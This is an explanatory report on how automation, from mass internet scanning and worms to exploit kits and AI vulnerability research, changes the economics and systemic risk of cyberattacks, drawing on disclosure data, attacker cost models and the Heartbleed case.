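# When cheap automation turns a tolerable cyberattack into a systemic threat: scanning, worms, exploit kits and AI vulnerability research

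## Software flaws, attacks and what makes a threat systemic

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow, such as reveal private files or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. For decades, finding flaws and writing exploits was slow work for skilled people, and companies and governments could mostly tolerate the damage. Automation has since made parts of that work faster and easier, one at a time, and each change altered how many machines attackers could reach. AI models that search code for flaws are the latest case.

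The closest thing to an official definition of a vulnerability comes from the CVE Program, an international effort that keeps the common list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a weakness qualifies if someone can exploit it to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. Coding mistakes and unsafe default settings both qualify. A flood of traffic that merely overwhelms a server generally does not, and neither does a malicious program, though it may use a vulnerability to get in.

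### The life of a flaw

Programmers usually introduce flaws without noticing, and a flaw can remain in working software for decades. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), mentions a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the bug in 2026.

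A criminal or a spy who finds a flaw will keep it quiet. CERT/CC, a US centre that mediates between the people who find flaws and the vendors (the companies or projects that make the software), describes the orderly route in its guide *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor, which checks the report, ranks it against other pending reports, and develops and tests a patch. Then the flaw and the patch become public, and the people who run the software install the patch. The finder usually gives the vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing any details, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026).

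Outsiders see little of this quiet period. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that no regulation requires a vendor to disclose a flaw just because it knows of one. In this account, the duty starts when a third party observes an attack, so the vendor decides how long to keep the flaw secret. The claim is too broad to cover China, which, as Mosk notes, has required vendors since 2021 to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. Even then, customers may still hear nothing.

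A disclosed flaw normally gets a CVE, a numbered entry in a common list of flaws. Large vendors such as Microsoft and Google issue the numbers for their own products. If a vendor does not answer, a researcher can get a number from an independent issuer and publish without the vendor's help. The patch is usually ready before disclosure. In a sample of 312 flaws, *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that the fix came before disclosure in 86% of cases and after it in 6%. In one of its examples, the corrected version of Apache James, an open-source mail server, reached a public software repository on 19 October 2017. The project announced it at 23:14 that night, then published a further notice and a copy on the code-hosting site GitHub the next day. Even a well-run release can therefore have two possible disclosure dates.

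A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, but public records don't show when that happens, because each organisation keeps its own installation dates. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, tried to rebuild the timelines of 3,758 exploited flaws from open data. Public records also don't show when a flaw entered the code, because they list the affected versions without dates. The two researchers found no published date for when any of the 3,758 flaws was reported to the vendor, or for when the vendor acknowledged the report.

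Attackers can exploit a flaw before anyone else knows of it, while the vendor is working on a patch, or long afterwards on machines whose owners never installed the patch. Public disclosure helps defenders fix the flaw, but it also alerts other attackers to it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers were using before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000-fold.

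### Zero-days, n-days and known exploited vulnerabilities

A flaw is exploited in the wild when someone uses it to attack systems without their owners' consent. The flaw is a zero-day if the attack comes before a patch or public notice exists, and an n-day if the attack comes after publication, where n is the number of days since publication.

Published figures define "zero-day" differently. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news report on work by the company's threat analysts, uses the term only for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of them. The IMF chart by Adrian and colleagues also counts flaws first attacked on the day of disclosure. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, a report for the security firm VulnCheck, uses a similar cutoff and finds that attackers had exploited 28.96% of the flaws it tracks on or before the day the CVE appeared. If a vendor publishes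 a flaw in the morning and attacks begin that afternoon, the flaw is an n-day by Greig's definition but a zero-day in the IMF chart. The difference matters more as attackers get quicker, because a rise in same-day attacks on published flaws can be mistaken for a rise in attacks on undisclosed ones.

A known exploited vulnerability, or KEV, is a flaw listed in a catalogue of those with evidence of real attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the best-known catalogue. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear action that owners can take before it is listed. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a honeypot, which is a decoy machine that researchers set up to attract attackers. Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing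 code that demonstrates the flaw do not count.

VulnCheck keeps a larger catalogue. Counts for the same year can differ widely. Garrity counts 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025, while Google's analysts, according to Greig, count 127. Definitions explain part of the gap, because Google counts only flaws both disclosed and exploited within the year, while VulnCheck also includes old flaws that attackers had only just begun to exploit.

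Only about 1% to 2% of disclosed software flaws are known to have been exploited. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's index of 418,263 CVE records, 3,690 had evidence of exploitation, or 0.9%. Mosk counted 5,718 exploited flaws in the combined CISA and VulnCheck catalogues, which would be about 1.4% of the same index. Among flaws published since 2024, he finds that about 1% had known exploitation within two or three months. For a group of mostly very large US technology firms, the share before April 2026 was higher, at 1.8% within two months, which fits the idea that attackers prefer software that many people run. The true share must be higher, since some attacks go unnoticed, but nobody can say by how much.

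A count of new flaws is a poor guide to danger, and patching policy has begun to reflect this. In June 2026, CISA told US federal agencies to patch by real-world risk instead of by severity score (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*).

A KEV count doesn't measure how widely each flaw is exploited. One listing may represent a single spying operation or a hundred thousand compromised machines. Mass exploitation, the use of one vulnerability against many unrelated systems in a short time, can therefore get much worse while the count barely changes.

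### The stages of an attack

An attacker generally has to find a flaw, develop an exploit for it, find targets that run the vulnerable software, deliver the attack to them, and profit from the result through ransom, theft or espionage. The attacker does the first two steps only once, however many victims follow, but has to repeat much of the remaining work for each target.

Automation has made these stages easier at different times. Mass scanning made it easier to find targets. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, made delivery easier. Exploit kits offered ready-made exploits to people who could not have written their own. AI models are now used to find flaws and develop exploits, the two stages that had stayed most dependent on expert labour. Adrian and colleagues similarly describe successive waves of technology that cut the cost, expertise and time an attack requires.

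However, an attack can still be difficult when one of its stages is easy. A complete list of vulnerable machines is of little use to someone with no exploit, and a gang with many exploits earns nothing if it cannot turn access into money. The hardest remaining stage limits how fast attackers can proceed. Defenders have bottlenecks too, and Sistany's main argument is that easier discovery has moved theirs from finding flaws to fixing them.

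### When a threat becomes systemic

People use "systemic" loosely in cybersecurity, though financial authorities have been more exact. Researchers at Carnegie, a US think tank, called systemic cyber risk a vague concept with no widely accepted definition, and judged that the high-impact events so far had been largely manageable.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) oversees the stability of the EU's financial system. Its report *Systemic cyber risk* (2020) defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption in that system that could seriously harm the wider economy. The report divides an incident into four phases. The first, context, covers the threats, weaknesses and safeguards that exist beforehand. In the second, shock, the incident damages machines and then the business that depends on them. In the third, amplification, the damage spreads through shared operations, financial losses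 or lost confidence. The fourth, the systemic event, occurs only if the total impact exceeds what the system can absorb. If detection and recovery are quick enough, the damage peaks below that threshold and the incident ends without becoming systemic. In its press release on the report, the ESRB (2020) put the tipping point for finance at the moment when important institutions are still technically able to lend but stop because they are unwilling.

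The 2026 IMF note focuses more on how one flaw can affect many banks. Banks share cloud services, operating systems and code libraries, so a flaw in a common component exposes many of them at once. Adrian and colleagues fear that AI will let attackers find and exploit the same weakness at many institutions within a short period, where earlier the incidents would have been isolated. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) explain the underlying problem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, though their subject is fleets of AI agents. Financial stability rests on the assumption that trouble mostly strikes one institution at a time, so that the others can absorb it. Shared infrastructure undermines that assumption because a single fault reaches every institution that relies on it at once.

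Apart from the parts specific to finance, these texts can be reduced to three tests for a systemic threat. Can it hit many organisations through a common cause, such as one flaw in software they all run? Can it exceed their capacity to recover? And can it harm people who were not themselves attacked?

Routine website defacement is an example of a tolerable harm. An intruder replaces a site's front page with a slogan, and the owner restores the page from a backup and closes the hole. Defacement can pass the first test, a common cause, if the intruder uses the same flaw on thousands of sites. But it fails the other tests because each owner can repair the damage with ordinary means and the site's visitors lose very little.

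Real incidents are harder to classify. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked files and demanded payment, infected about 230,000 computers in more than 150 countries through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already issued a patch. The infections had a common cause and did some harm to bystanders, since Britain's National Health Service lost the use of some computers and MRI scanners. But a researcher soon discovered a kill switch in the program, owners patched the machines it had not yet reached, and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) concluded that no systemic event had occurred.

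NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, followed in June 2017. It spread from Ukraine through the internal networks of companies with offices there, including the shipping firm Maersk, which held 15–20% of its market. Maersk seems to have recovered its data only because one server happened to be offline. In the ESRB's view, losing that data completely and permanently could arguably have had systemic repercussions for the world economy. Both incidents were absorbed, but in NotPetya's case this depended on one server, so past survival is weaker evidence of resilience than it looks. Because of cross-border links like Maersk's, Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) treats close international coordination as a condition for containing the systemic risks of the new AI capabilities.

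### What would count as a step change

One record month is not enough to establish a step change, which is a lasting shift in the level or growth of exploitation. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. That is a record for disclosure, and exploitation could have stayed flat. Exploitation data can also contain false records. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws gained 287 entries on 3 November 2021 because it opened that day.

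The totals for 2026 are still hard to dismiss. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November, while another tally, CVE.ICU, gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck estimates that the share exploited is stable at about 1.4%. If that share holds for the new flaws, the number that attackers use will have doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400. It may not hold, because evidence of exploitation trails disclosure and many of the flaws AI has found may not interest attackers.

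A doubling would not settle whether the threat is systemic, either. Exploitation could rise permanently and remain within what organisations can repair, much as defacement does, and a single worm could overwhelm them in an otherwise quiet year. The question about AI therefore has two parts. The first is whether models that find and exploit flaws are causing a lasting rise in exploitation or making it grow faster. The second is whether the resulting attacks could spread through common software faster than organisations can recover, and seriously harm people who were never the target.

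## How the cost of an attack decides who gets attacked

Attackers never exploit most published flaws, and most people with careless security habits get through the year unharmed. Cost explains much of this. A criminal who attacks for money has to earn back what the attack cost, and most combinations of flaw and victim would bring in too little. Automation makes some of these attacks profitable, and which ones depends on which cost it lowers.

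### Fixed cost, marginal cost and the break-even point

The fixed cost of an attack is the one-off expense of finding a flaw and writing an exploit. The marginal cost is what each further target adds, which includes locating the machine, delivering the attack and dealing with the victim afterwards. Call the fixed cost *F* and the marginal cost *c*. If a fraction *q* of attempts succeed and each success brings in *v*, an average target is worth *qv* − *c*. With *N* reachable targets, the attack pays when

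*N* > *F* / (*qv* − *c*)

Suppose an exploit costs $100,000 to develop, attacking each target costs $10, and one attack in five succeeds, earning $100. Each attack then earns $20 on average, or $10 after its own cost, so the attacker needs 10,000 targets to break even. If the exploit costs only $1,000, the attacker needs 100. But if each attack costs $25, the attacker loses an average of $5 per target, even if the exploit is free.

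The table varies the two costs and keeps *q* at 0.2 and *v* at $100. All the figures are illustrative.

| Case | Fixed cost | Marginal cost | Break-even number of targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $100,000 | $10 | 10,000 |
| Cheaper scanning or delivery | $100,000 | $1 | about 5,260 |
| One exploit shared by 100 buyers | $1,000 each | $10 | 100 each |
| Cheaper exploit development | $1,000 | $10 | 100 |
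| Cheaper development and delivery | $1,000 | $1 | about 53 |
| Expensive work on every victim | any | $25 | never pays |

Mass scanning and worms mainly lower *c*. Scanning also raises *N*, since an attacker can't reach a machine without knowing where it is. The saving looks modest in the table because the attacker still has to recover the $100,000. It matters far more where the marginal cost had been prohibitive. For example, a fall from $25 to $10 makes an attack that could never pay profitable beyond 10,000 targets.

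Exploit kits spread the cost of development over many buyers without lowering it. Together, the hundred buyers in the table still need 10,000 targets, but none of them needs $100,000 or the skill to write an exploit. AI vulnerability research lowers *F* itself, and AI systems that also carry out the intrusion may lower *c*.

### Why careless users mostly escape

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) of Microsoft Research sorted attacks by how their costs grow. The cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, grows much more slowly than the number of targets, while the cost of a non-scalable attack, such as a message written after studying the recipient, grows in proportion to it. In both cases, the reward is the number of people attacked, times the share who fall for it, times the average value taken from each victim.

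One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. Herley assumed that the campaign just broke even and calculated that an attacker who spent an hour on each person, at the minimum wage, could reach only 386 people for the same money. To match the spammer's earnings, that attacker would have to earn roughly 900,000 times as much per person approached.

Better persuasion can't close that gap. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, only 4.5 times as many. A targeted attacker therefore has to choose victims who are worth far more than average and can be recognised from outside, which means ignoring almost everyone. Wealth is concentrated enough for this to work, since by Herley's figures fewer than 2% of Americans own more than the average.

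Scalable attacks reach everyone, and Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* why they don't do more harm. One survey found that about 20% of people used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked each year below 5%. The common security maxim that a defence is only as good as its weakest link holds for someone with a determined personal enemy, but two billion internet users could not each have had such an enemy.

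Florêncio and Herley instead modelled a crowd of attackers facing a crowd of users, where no attacker knows in advance who is careless or rich. A type of attack pays only if

(1 − *s*) × (the sum of *p* × *G* over all users attacked) > *C*(*N*)

Here *p* is the chance that a given user succumbs, *G* is the gain from that user, *s* is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, and *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking *N* users. The attacker's profit depends on the average return across all the users attacked, so careful users protect careless ones by making the whole attack unprofitable.

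Their main example is a dog's name used as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of customers do this, and that a script can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all break into the same accounts and have to share the proceeds. If each account holds $100, each attacker earns an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked.

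Those percentages are assumptions, and the model leaves out spies, vandals and anyone with a grudge. It also describes consumers' accounts, where different people make different mistakes. A software flaw, by contrast, exposes everyone who runs the unpatched program.

### Many users of the same software

Florêncio and Herley concluded that diversity can matter more than strength. Everyone can be careless, provided they are careless in different ways. They trace the idea that diversity matters in computing to a 2003 paper by Geer and colleagues, *Cyber Insecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. In a software monoculture, where most machines run the same software, one exploit can work on every such machine that lacks the patch, so the attacker pays *F* once and gets a very large *N*.

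A monoculture also makes losses correlated, meaning they tend to happen together. If 1,000 organisations run different software and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in any year, about ten have a breach in a typical year, and more than 25 would be extraordinary. If they all run the same program, and the 1% is instead the chance that somebody attacks all of them through it, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 have a breach at once. The long-run average is still ten a year, but repair firms and insurers that can cope with 25 cases may be unable to handle 1,000.

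A shared weakness can attract attackers. Nagaraj and Lee show this for fleets of AI agents built on one model, when the attacker's gain grows with the size of the fleet but the cost of the attack stays the same. Popular software gives attackers the same incentive.

### Why mass attackers keep using old exploits

One might expect attackers to write an exploit for every new flaw in a popular program, but they exploit only a small share of them. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this by the fixed cost of development. Their attacker already has an exploit that works. The number of machines open to it shrinks as owners install patches, but keeping it in use costs little compared with building another. The best plan is to do nothing new until the old exploit stops earning enough. The model gives the waiting time before the next exploit as

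*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln[ *C*/*r* − (*δ*/(*λ* + *δ*)) × *M* ]

*C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* the revenue per machine, *λ* the rate at which owners patch, *M* the number of new machines the exploit opens up, and *δ* the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The ratio *C*/*r* is roughly the number of machines needed to pay for the exploit, so it corresponds to *F*/(*qv* − *c*) in the simpler formula. The wait is longer if the exploit is expensive and shorter if it reaches many new machines. A second exploit for the same version of a program reaches no new machines, so the attacker should rarely bother with one. With ordinary discount rates, the wait in the model is 100 days or more.

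The three researchers tested these predictions on records from the security firm Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years and ended by 2013. They compared successive attacks on similar machines, using about 2.3 million observations. Repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common pattern in every category of software. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

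Attackers exploited two flaws in version 7 of the browser Internet Explorer on a large scale, an apparent exception to the rule. This still fits the model, which predicts that attackers will make another exploit when doing so takes little effort. The second exploit was largely a rearranged copy of the first and took almost no effort to make.

Results for server software were mixed, and the regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge that exploit writers may be few and overworked rather than unwilling to write more exploits, though they find this hard to reconcile with the busy underground exploit markets. The difference hardly matters for a forecast about AI, because cheap exploit development would reduce both a shortage of skill and any reluctance to spend.

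If *C* falls close to zero, the attacker no longer has a reason to wait. The attacker can then add a new exploit at any time, even for a small gain, and begins to resemble the all-powerful opponent of traditional security models. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit a stable share of flaws, about 1.4%, but its data come from a time when most exploits were expensive. On this model, the share should rise as exploits get cheaper, unless something else holds attackers back.

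### The bottleneck after the break-in

The work that follows a successful intrusion might hold attackers back. Making one stage of an attack cheaper changes little if another stage was the constraint. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) gives the example of stolen bank passwords. Thieves can collect passwords automatically and in bulk, but banks can reverse most transfers. The thief therefore needs a money mule, a person who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in an irreversible form. A mule is good for one or two transfers before the bank notices. The supply of mules limits the business, so a thief who steals twice as many passwords mostly ends up with more unused ones. Herley argues that this is why stolen credentials reportedly sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

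Infected computers were not worth much either. Herley cites a market price of $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed countries. At that price, an attacker who spent $100,000 on an exploit would have to infect between about 560,000 and a million machines to recover the money, even if each infection were free.

The same is true of the example attack in the table. If $8 of its $10 marginal cost is spent on turning access into money, free scanning and delivery would lower the break-even point only from 10,000 targets to about 8,300.

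A shortage of labour can also limit an attack that would otherwise be profitable. A gang that has time for only 500 successful break-ins before owners patch the flaw takes in $50,000, which doesn't cover a $100,000 exploit. If the exploit costs $1,000, the gang makes money but still has only 500 victims. The total number of victims rises only if more gangs join in, and they may compete for the same money mules.

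The difficulty of choosing targets also limits attacks that need individual effort. In one of Herley's examples, only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker must then find an outward sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. Few tests of any kind are that good. Herley mentions mammograms, for which the comparable ratio is about 14.5.

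AI won't speed up every stage of an attack equally. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that network scans are already automatic and that a phishing attack can't proceed until someone opens the email. The network limits how fast files can be stolen, and encrypting a disk takes the same time whether a human or an AI gives the command. Skilled intruders often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

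All of this restrains people who attack for profit, but the break-even formula puts no ceiling on systemic harm. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) reports that WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, while its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom, or about a dollar for each infected computer. Investigators attributed the attack to North Korea, and a state may have reasons to attack other than profit.

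### Small organisations and rarely used software

Murphy and Stone argue that AI will expose what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Many such firms escaped harm because trained attackers were scarce and had more worthwhile targets.

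Murphy and Stone expect AI agents to take over much of the operator's work during an intrusion, and to coach people who could not have attacked anyone before. They also expect arrests to become less of a deterrent, because investigators often identify culprits by their habits and reused code, and an AI system can avoid leaving such traces. One of their main examples is Equifax, the credit agency that lost records on about 148 million Americans in 2017 after it missed a patch on an old application. An audit years earlier had listed eight deficiencies in its patching, so the case shows how long a company can leave known problems unfixed. It is weaker evidence about whether obscurity protects a company, because Equifax's records were always worth an attacker's time.

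*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers have concentrated on popular software because analysing a program and building a reliable exploit for it costs about the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. If that work became cheaper, it would be worth attacking the "long tail" of niche web services and barely maintained devices, some of which offer a way into more important systems.

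The two arguments depend on different terms of the formula. If an exploit for a program with 500 installations costs $100,000, each installation has to yield $200 after marginal costs, and attackers will probably leave the program alone. If the exploit costs $1,000, each installation has to yield only $2, so a fall in *F* is enough to make the program worth attacking.

By contrast, cheaper exploits make little difference to the safety of a small accountancy firm that runs Windows, because somebody has already paid for exploits that work on unpatched Windows machines. The firm has been protected because its files and bank balance didn't justify an operator's time. It loses that protection only if *c* falls, or if each attempt becomes more likely to succeed or more lucrative.

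The bottleneck argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim about small organisations. After breaking in, someone still has to work out what the victim can pay, negotiate, and get the money out, and for a small victim that effort may cost more than it brings in. Murphy and Stone accept that access alone does little damage, but they point to a security company's demonstration in which an AI agent extracted data far faster than attackers had before. Zhuo and colleagues go further and expect AI agents to read through a victim's documents and images, pick out what is most valuable and adapt the attack to it, which would both raise *v* and lower *c*.

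Language models can plausibly sort through files. The objection still applies to recruiting mules and getting money past a bank's fraud checks, because these depend more on other people.

Lohn offers some comfort to the well defended. When a worm or botnet attacks a given target today, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed, because each is a copy of the last. AI could make every attempt different, so that persistence pays. If a target has *n* independent defences and each fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts gets through is

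1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)^*N*

With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of success. Keeping the chance that low against five million attempts takes about 27 defences. Lohn finds that this growth favours the defender, who only has to add layers while the attacker has to multiply the number of attempts. But the same formula gives poor results for firms that start with very few defences. With three such defences, five attempts succeed about a third of the time, and fifty succeed about 98% of the time. Lohn's result therefore makes the outlook worse for the organisations Murphy and Stone have in mind.

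Attacks on the long tail would each use a different flaw, so the losses wouldn't necessarily come all at once, as they do in a monoculture. They could still come close together if many attackers gained the same AI capability at about the same time and used it to attack thousands of neglected programs within a few weeks, in which case the common cause would be the attackers' tool rather than the victims' software.

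## Mass scanning and the cost of finding targets

An attacker with a working exploit still has to find machines it will work on. Internet-wide scanning finds them by trying every address. The scanner sends a short message to each address on a given port, a numbered channel that a particular kind of service normally uses, and records which machines reply. Further messages to those machines often reveal what software they run, and sometimes whether they have a particular flaw. This gives whoever runs the scan a list of targets without breaking into any of them.

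### From months to under an hour

The older internet addressing system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) noted in *ZMap*, the paper that introduced their free scanner of that name, that many developers assumed nobody could check them all. Earlier surveys had taken a lot of work. A 2008 census of the visible internet took three months, Durumeric said in a talk also titled *ZMap*. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took three months with three machines to collect the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A year later, other researchers did the same in 25 hours with 25 rented cloud machines. Criminals had an easier option because they could spread the work over hijacked computers.

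ZMap, running on one entry-level server with a fast university connection, scanned one port across the public IPv4 internet in about 44 minutes and found an estimated 98% of the machines listening on it. Nmap, the usual tool, was better suited to examining a few machines closely. In a test on a million addresses, ZMap ran about 1,300 times faster than the quickest Nmap configuration, which would have taken about two months to scan the whole internet. ZMap's developers could scan and collect the certificates in less than ten hours.

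To show what an attacker could do with this speed, Durumeric and the rest of the ZMap team studied a set of flaws in software that lets home devices find one another on a network. A researcher had disclosed the flaws on 29 January 2013, when patches already existed for much of the software. On 11 February, the team scanned for vulnerable devices, using a test that had taken them about four hours to write. In under two hours they found at least 3.4 million, or more than 470 a second. They warned that an attacker could have infected all of them in about the same time.

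Deliberately hiding a server also gave little protection. The anonymity network Tor keeps some of its entry points, called bridges, off public lists so that governments can't block them. Two scans identified 79% to 86% of them.

The 44-minute figure has limits. It applies to IPv4, and the newer IPv6 system has far too many addresses to try one by one. People scan it anyway, and *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) found steady growth between 2022 and 2024 in the probes reaching a large content delivery network. The figure also covers a single port, while many services run on unusual ones. A study that Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024) cite in *Ten Years of ZMap* found only 3% of web services on the standard port for unencrypted traffic. A quick scan in 2013 therefore missed a lot. By 2024 several organisations were scanning every port, which nobody did in 2015, according to Griffioen,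 Koursiounis and colleagues (2024), in *Have you SYN me?*

### Who scans, and who keeps the index

Researchers measure scanning with network telescopes, which are blocks of unused addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so most of what arrives is scanning or stray traffic from attacks elsewhere. *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning* (Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman, 2014) reports 10.8 million scans in January 2014, counted with a telescope of 5.5 million addresses. A large share probably came from machines infected with Conficker, a worm from 2008. Among the remaining scans, the 0.28% that covered more than 1% of the internet produced nearly 80% of the traffic.

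Universities and security companies ran some of the big scans and explained them on public web pages. Most of the big scans came from China or from "bulletproof" hosting companies, which ignore complaints about their customers, and had no public explanation. The researchers couldn't establish the purpose of these scans and inferred malice from the hosts' reputation.

Few of the scanned networks reacted. The University of Michigan, where all three researchers worked, was running the third most aggressive scanning campaign on the internet, yet only about 0.05% of the address space had become unreachable from its scanners. More than half of the organisations that blocked them started after more than a year of daily scans, probably because someone noticed the traffic in a log while doing other work.

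Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, was one of the heaviest scanners. Its six servers sent an estimated 209 billion probes that month. In late December 2013, a researcher disclosed a backdoor in home routers from Linksys and other brands, and Shodan was scanning for it within 48 hours. By the end of January, 22 machines had run 43 large scans for the backdoor. Some of the machines belonged to security consultancies or academic institutions, and many others to unidentified customers of hosting companies.

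A search engine reduces the work of finding targets further, because its users can search an index that somebody else has built. Scanning still took effort after ZMap. In *A Search Engine Backed by Internet-Wide Scanning*, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) list what was required to answer even a simple question, including writing a scanner, labelling the devices it found, negotiating with network administrators and responding to complaints. With their own search engine, Censys, they did that work once for all users.

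This meant small organisations lost the protection of being unknown. A dentist's unpatched server now appears in the same search results as a bank's. The dentist may still not be worth an attacker's time, but the attacker no longer has to find the server by chance.

### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014, the OpenSSL project disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in its widely used encryption software. The flaw let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular had been vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100.

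The researchers searched traffic recordings from several research networks and a honeypot. They found no attack before the disclosure, although the recordings didn't cover every month. The first came 21 hours and 29 minutes afterward, from a machine at the University of Latvia. By the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 sources. About two thirds of the attempts came from two public services that let people test whether a site was vulnerable, so these figures overstate the number of attackers. Only a handful of sources appeared to be scanning the whole internet, though one would have been enough to compile a complete list of vulnerable sites.

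About 22 hours after disclosure, all but five of the top 100 sites were safe, and the rest followed within another day or so. Among the top million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two days. That share fell to 3.1% by 4 June, with little progress after the first two weeks. The most prominent sites patched at about the time the first attacks appeared, but thousands of less prominent ones remained vulnerable and easy to find for weeks.

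Three weeks after disclosure, a new scan found 588,686 vulnerable machines. The researchers excluded embedded devices, which their owners probably couldn't patch, and identified the network operators responsible for most of the rest. They randomly divided these operators into two groups and, on 28 April, emailed each operator in the first group a list of its vulnerable machines. Eight days later, 39.5% of the first group had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of the second, which had not yet been emailed. The second group caught up after the researchers emailed it too.

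Seventeen of the operators answered a survey. All had already heard of Heartbleed and done something about it. Most said vulnerable machines remained because they had missed them or didn't control them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the emails worked by pointing to particular machines rather than by alerting operators to the flaw.

### What defenders get from scanning

Austria's national response team used scans to track Heartbleed repairs. CERT.at's *Heartbleed in Österreich* (2014) reports that the number of vulnerable web servers under the .at domain fell from 1,850 in April to 740 by the end of July. Without scans, the team would have had to rely on owners to report their own exposure, and the survey suggests some owners didn't know they were exposed.

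Scanning of this kind has since become an industry. In early 2024, ZMap accounted for about 35% of the scanning packets that a large network telescope received over TCP, the internet's main connection protocol. A ten-year review by Durumeric and colleagues found that most ZMap traffic came from security companies and cloud providers. More than a dozen companies sell services that show customers which of their machines are visible from the internet, and countries including Britain use scan data to warn organisations at risk. Attackers use ZMap too, and the developers of two botnets, networks of hijacked devices, have built it into their malware.

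Defenders also learn from attackers' scans. Someone who tries an exploit on every address will eventually hit a decoy, and much of the data on exploitation comes from such encounters. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet and warns network owners, was the first to report attacks on 57 of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck itself saw 61 of the 495 exploited on real vulnerable machines that it runs as bait. Data gathered this way capture indiscriminate attacks better than targeted ones, because a spy who attacks three chosen companies may never touch a decoy.

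### How much scanning there is now

Scanning has grown sharply. Griffioen and colleagues operate a network telescope of about 71,500 addresses, which received 11 million scanning packets a day in 2015 and 345 million a day in 2024. Each address went from receiving roughly one packet every nine minutes to one every 18 seconds. The number of scans and their speed grew more slowly than the traffic, and some of the growth comes from the security industry, so the 30-fold rise in packets doesn't mean that hostile interest rose 30-fold.

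Unsolicited traffic grew much less in another long record. *Merit Network Telescope* (Ismail, Hammad and colleagues, 2025) found only a slight upward trend between 2006 and 2024, although the number of spikes per year doubled from 2020. However, the telescope lost 60% of its addresses in 2018, so its raw totals understate the growth.

Figures from commercial sensors are more recent but harder to interpret. GreyNoise's *2026 State of the Edge Report* (2026) gives an average of 212 exploitation attempts per second in the second half of 2025. One hosting network sent 14% of the malicious traffic GreyNoise recorded in that period. In March 2026, the same network's sessions rose from 9.7 million to 55.4 million in a week. A monthly jump in such figures may therefore come from one customer of one hosting company. Counting sources instead of sessions doesn't solve the problem, because GreyNoise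 found that networks with huge numbers of new addresses were sending traffic whose origin was easy to fake.

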